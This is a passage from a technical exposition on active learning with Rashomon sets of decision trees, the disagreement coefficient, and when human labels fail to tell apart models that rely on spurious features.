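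DivDis compares a handful of heads. For small decision trees, a developer can list the whole Rashomon set and ask about the inputs that divide it most. Nguyen, Hoffman and McCormick (2025), in *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning*, do this in a loop:

1. List all near-optimal trees for the current labelled data with TreeFARMS.
2. Group the trees that make identical predictions on every unlabelled candidate, and keep one tree from each group.
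3. Let these trees vote on each candidate and calculate the vote entropy, −Σ v log v, where v is the share of votes for a label and the sum runs over the labels.
4. Ask a person to label the candidate with the highest entropy, add it to the training data and start again.

The second step is needed because many trees can express the same rule. If nine trees follow the background and one follows the shape, the entropy on a conflict input is 0.47 bits. An input that splits the ten trees seven to three scores 0.88 and would rank first, even if the trees differ there only by a minor variation. With one tree per rule, the conflict input scores the maximum of 1 bit.

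Unlike the pattern Rashomon ratio, the grouping uses predictions on the unlabelled candidates, so the four toy rules stay in separate groups if the candidates include both kinds of conflict input.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on five small datasets against random labelling and a committee of 100 random-forest trees. Their method did better on all five, by up to 20 per cent on the artificial dataset MONK-1. As labels accumulated, the number of distinct patterns fell, eventually to one, but the number of duplicate trees usually kept growing, so a developer who counted trees would have thought the ambiguity was getting worse.

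The method sometimes did slightly worse than a version that kept all the duplicates. The test sets held only 25 to 40 examples, and an average run on 200 COMPAS records took more than eight hours. Nguyen and colleagues claim faster theoretical convergence in their abstract but leave the proof to future work.

The follow-up by Nguyen, McTavish and colleagues (2026), *REALITrees*, keeps every near-optimal tree and weights its vote by exp(−β × loss), so that better trees count for more. They argue that pruning throws away information about how many good trees support a pattern. Across 20 datasets, this method typically reached 70 per cent of the possible gain in accuracy with less than half the labels that random labelling needed.

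### The disagreement coefficient

How many answers a system needs depends on how quickly each one shrinks the set of disputed inputs. The disagreement coefficient, which the learning theorist Steve Hanneke introduced, measures this. Let f* be the best rule in the class, and consider all the rules that differ from f* on at most a share r of the inputs. Let D(r) be the share of inputs on which at least two of these rules disagree. The coefficient is

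θ(r₀) = the largest value of D(r)/r over all r above r₀.

Each rule close to f* differs from it on only a few inputs, but many such rules together may differ from it on a great many. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each rule gives 1 above some cutoff. The rules within r of f* have cutoffs at most r away from its cutoff, so together they differ from it on a strip of width 2r, and θ is 2. In the factory with serial numbers, the rule "only this item is faulty" differs from "no item is faulty" on a single item. With 10,000 equally common items, these rules together differ from "no item is faulty" on every item, so θ is 10,000. For the four toy rules on new pictures with ten per cent conflict inputs of each kind, θ is 2, because two rules each differ from f* on ten per cent of the pictures and together differ from it on 20 per cent.

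The coefficient determines how many questions a learner asks if it asks only when the remaining rules disagree. In the cutoff example, it asks about a new number only if that number falls between the nearest labelled numbers on either side of the cutoff. The probability of this is about 2/t for the t-th number, so the learner asks about 20 questions in 10,000 inputs. In the factory example, it has to ask about all 10,000 items.

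Gelbhart and El-Yaniv prove that this connection is general. If some rule in the class is always right, the following three statements are equivalent, up to logarithmic factors:

- A system that answers only where it is almost certain to match the best rule defers on a share of inputs that falls like 1/m, where m is the number of examples.
- The disagreement coefficient stays bounded as r₀ shrinks.
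- A learner that asks for a label exactly where such a system would defer needs a number of labels that grows like log m, not like m.

If θ is small, the system rarely defers. The rules that fit the first m examples are within about 1/m of the best rule, so they disagree on at most about θ/m of the inputs. Summed over m, this means the expected number of deferrals grows only logarithmically. Conversely, suppose some rule within 1/m of the best one disagrees with it on an input. That rule fits all m examples with probability at least one quarter, and when it does, the system has to defer on that input because the rule could be the true one. So if the system rarely defers, there are few such inputs, and θ is small.

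Frequent deferral and slow learning have the same cause. If a system still defers on a large share of cases after many answers, the next few answers are unlikely to reveal much about which model is right.

If the best rule is wrong on a share R of inputs, the deferral rate has an extra term of about R that never goes away, and the number of questions has an extra term of about R × m. Gelbhart and El-Yaniv give an example in which the correct label is always 0 and the class has just two rules. One wrongly gives 1 on, say, the first five per cent of inputs, and the other does so on the last five per cent. The two rules are equally good, so a system guaranteed to match the best rule defers on ten per cent of inputs, however many of them people label.

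The theorem also assumes that the learner's questions come from the same distribution as the inputs it will be used on. The four rules always agree on the toy training distribution, so a learner that receives only pictures from it never asks a question.

### When the answers do not settle the question

Conflict inputs may be rare. If they make up one picture in 1,000, a developer needs about 3,000 pictures for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. The wait does little harm to a system that defers whenever its rules disagree, because it will defer when a conflict input arrives. The wait is worse for a developer who has to pick one model now. If the unlabelled collection has no conflict inputs, every head gets the same score on the 16 labelled cases, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

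The outcome of a deferred case can also come too late to be useful. The Spanish risk tool that Singh and Castillo studied predicts a return to prison within five years, so the outcome is known only after that time. By then, the system may have handled thousands of similar cases.

The person who answers may rely on the same misleading feature as the models. If the labeller of the toy pictures goes by background, the two answers are 0 and 1, and only the background rule is left. The system then stops deferring, so replacing the labeller with a more careful one no longer helps. A single mistake can also leave the wrong rule. If only the first answer is wrong, the labels are 0 and 0, which leaves "both", a rule that nobody intended.

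Taking the majority answer of three people protects against independent errors. If each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, but this does not help if all three judge by the background. The noisy-label experiments in *REALITrees* cover only independent errors, because Nguyen and colleagues flipped labels at random. Their method's lead over random forests grew with moderate noise and vanished when they flipped 45 per cent of the labels.

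Some features always occur together in the available inputs. If shape and background match in every unlabelled picture, the four rules give the same answer for each one, so labelling more of them would not show which rule is right. The developer can sometimes create the missing input, for example by photographing the object in front of another background, but first has to suspect that the background matters. For other features this is impossible. If two gene variants are nearly always inherited together, nobody can rearrange a patient's genes to find out which one affects the pressure in the eye.

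A label can only decide between the models already in the set, so the last one left can still be wrong. If the set contains the rules "background" and "either", for example, a label of 1 for a case with shape 1 and background 0 leaves only "either". If the set contains "background" and "both", the same label leaves neither rule. This is more useful because the developer learns that the right rule was missing.

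On the bird task, Lee and colleagues used labels to choose between two ordinarily trained networks, and accuracy in the worst group was 36.0 per cent, against 34.8 for the plain ensemble. Both networks had presumably learned the background, so there was no better one to choose. The number of heads matters because labels can only help to choose among the heads available. On pictures made of four smaller images, the best of two heads reached 66.5 per cent on the house number and the best of four reached 75.1. None of the four heads scored above 53.4 per cent on the colour photograph, although a network trained on that image alone reaches 68.7.

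The way a developer defines the set can also exclude a rule without anyone noticing. In *REALITrees*, a tree's loss is its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, and the tolerance is a percentage of the best tree's loss. The toy rules "shape" and "background" need two leaves each, while "both" and "either" need three. All four make no errors, so the larger trees have a loss 50 per cent higher, and any tolerance below that excludes them. The answer to one deferred case then appears to settle which rule is right, even if the true rule is "either".

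When Nguyen and colleagues generated labels from a weighted sum of 20 features, which small trees cannot express, every tree committee they tested did worse than labelling randomly chosen cases. A developer can guard against this by also labelling a random sample of the cases that the system answered itself. If the system is wrong on ten per cent of the cases it answers, 29 labels give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error.
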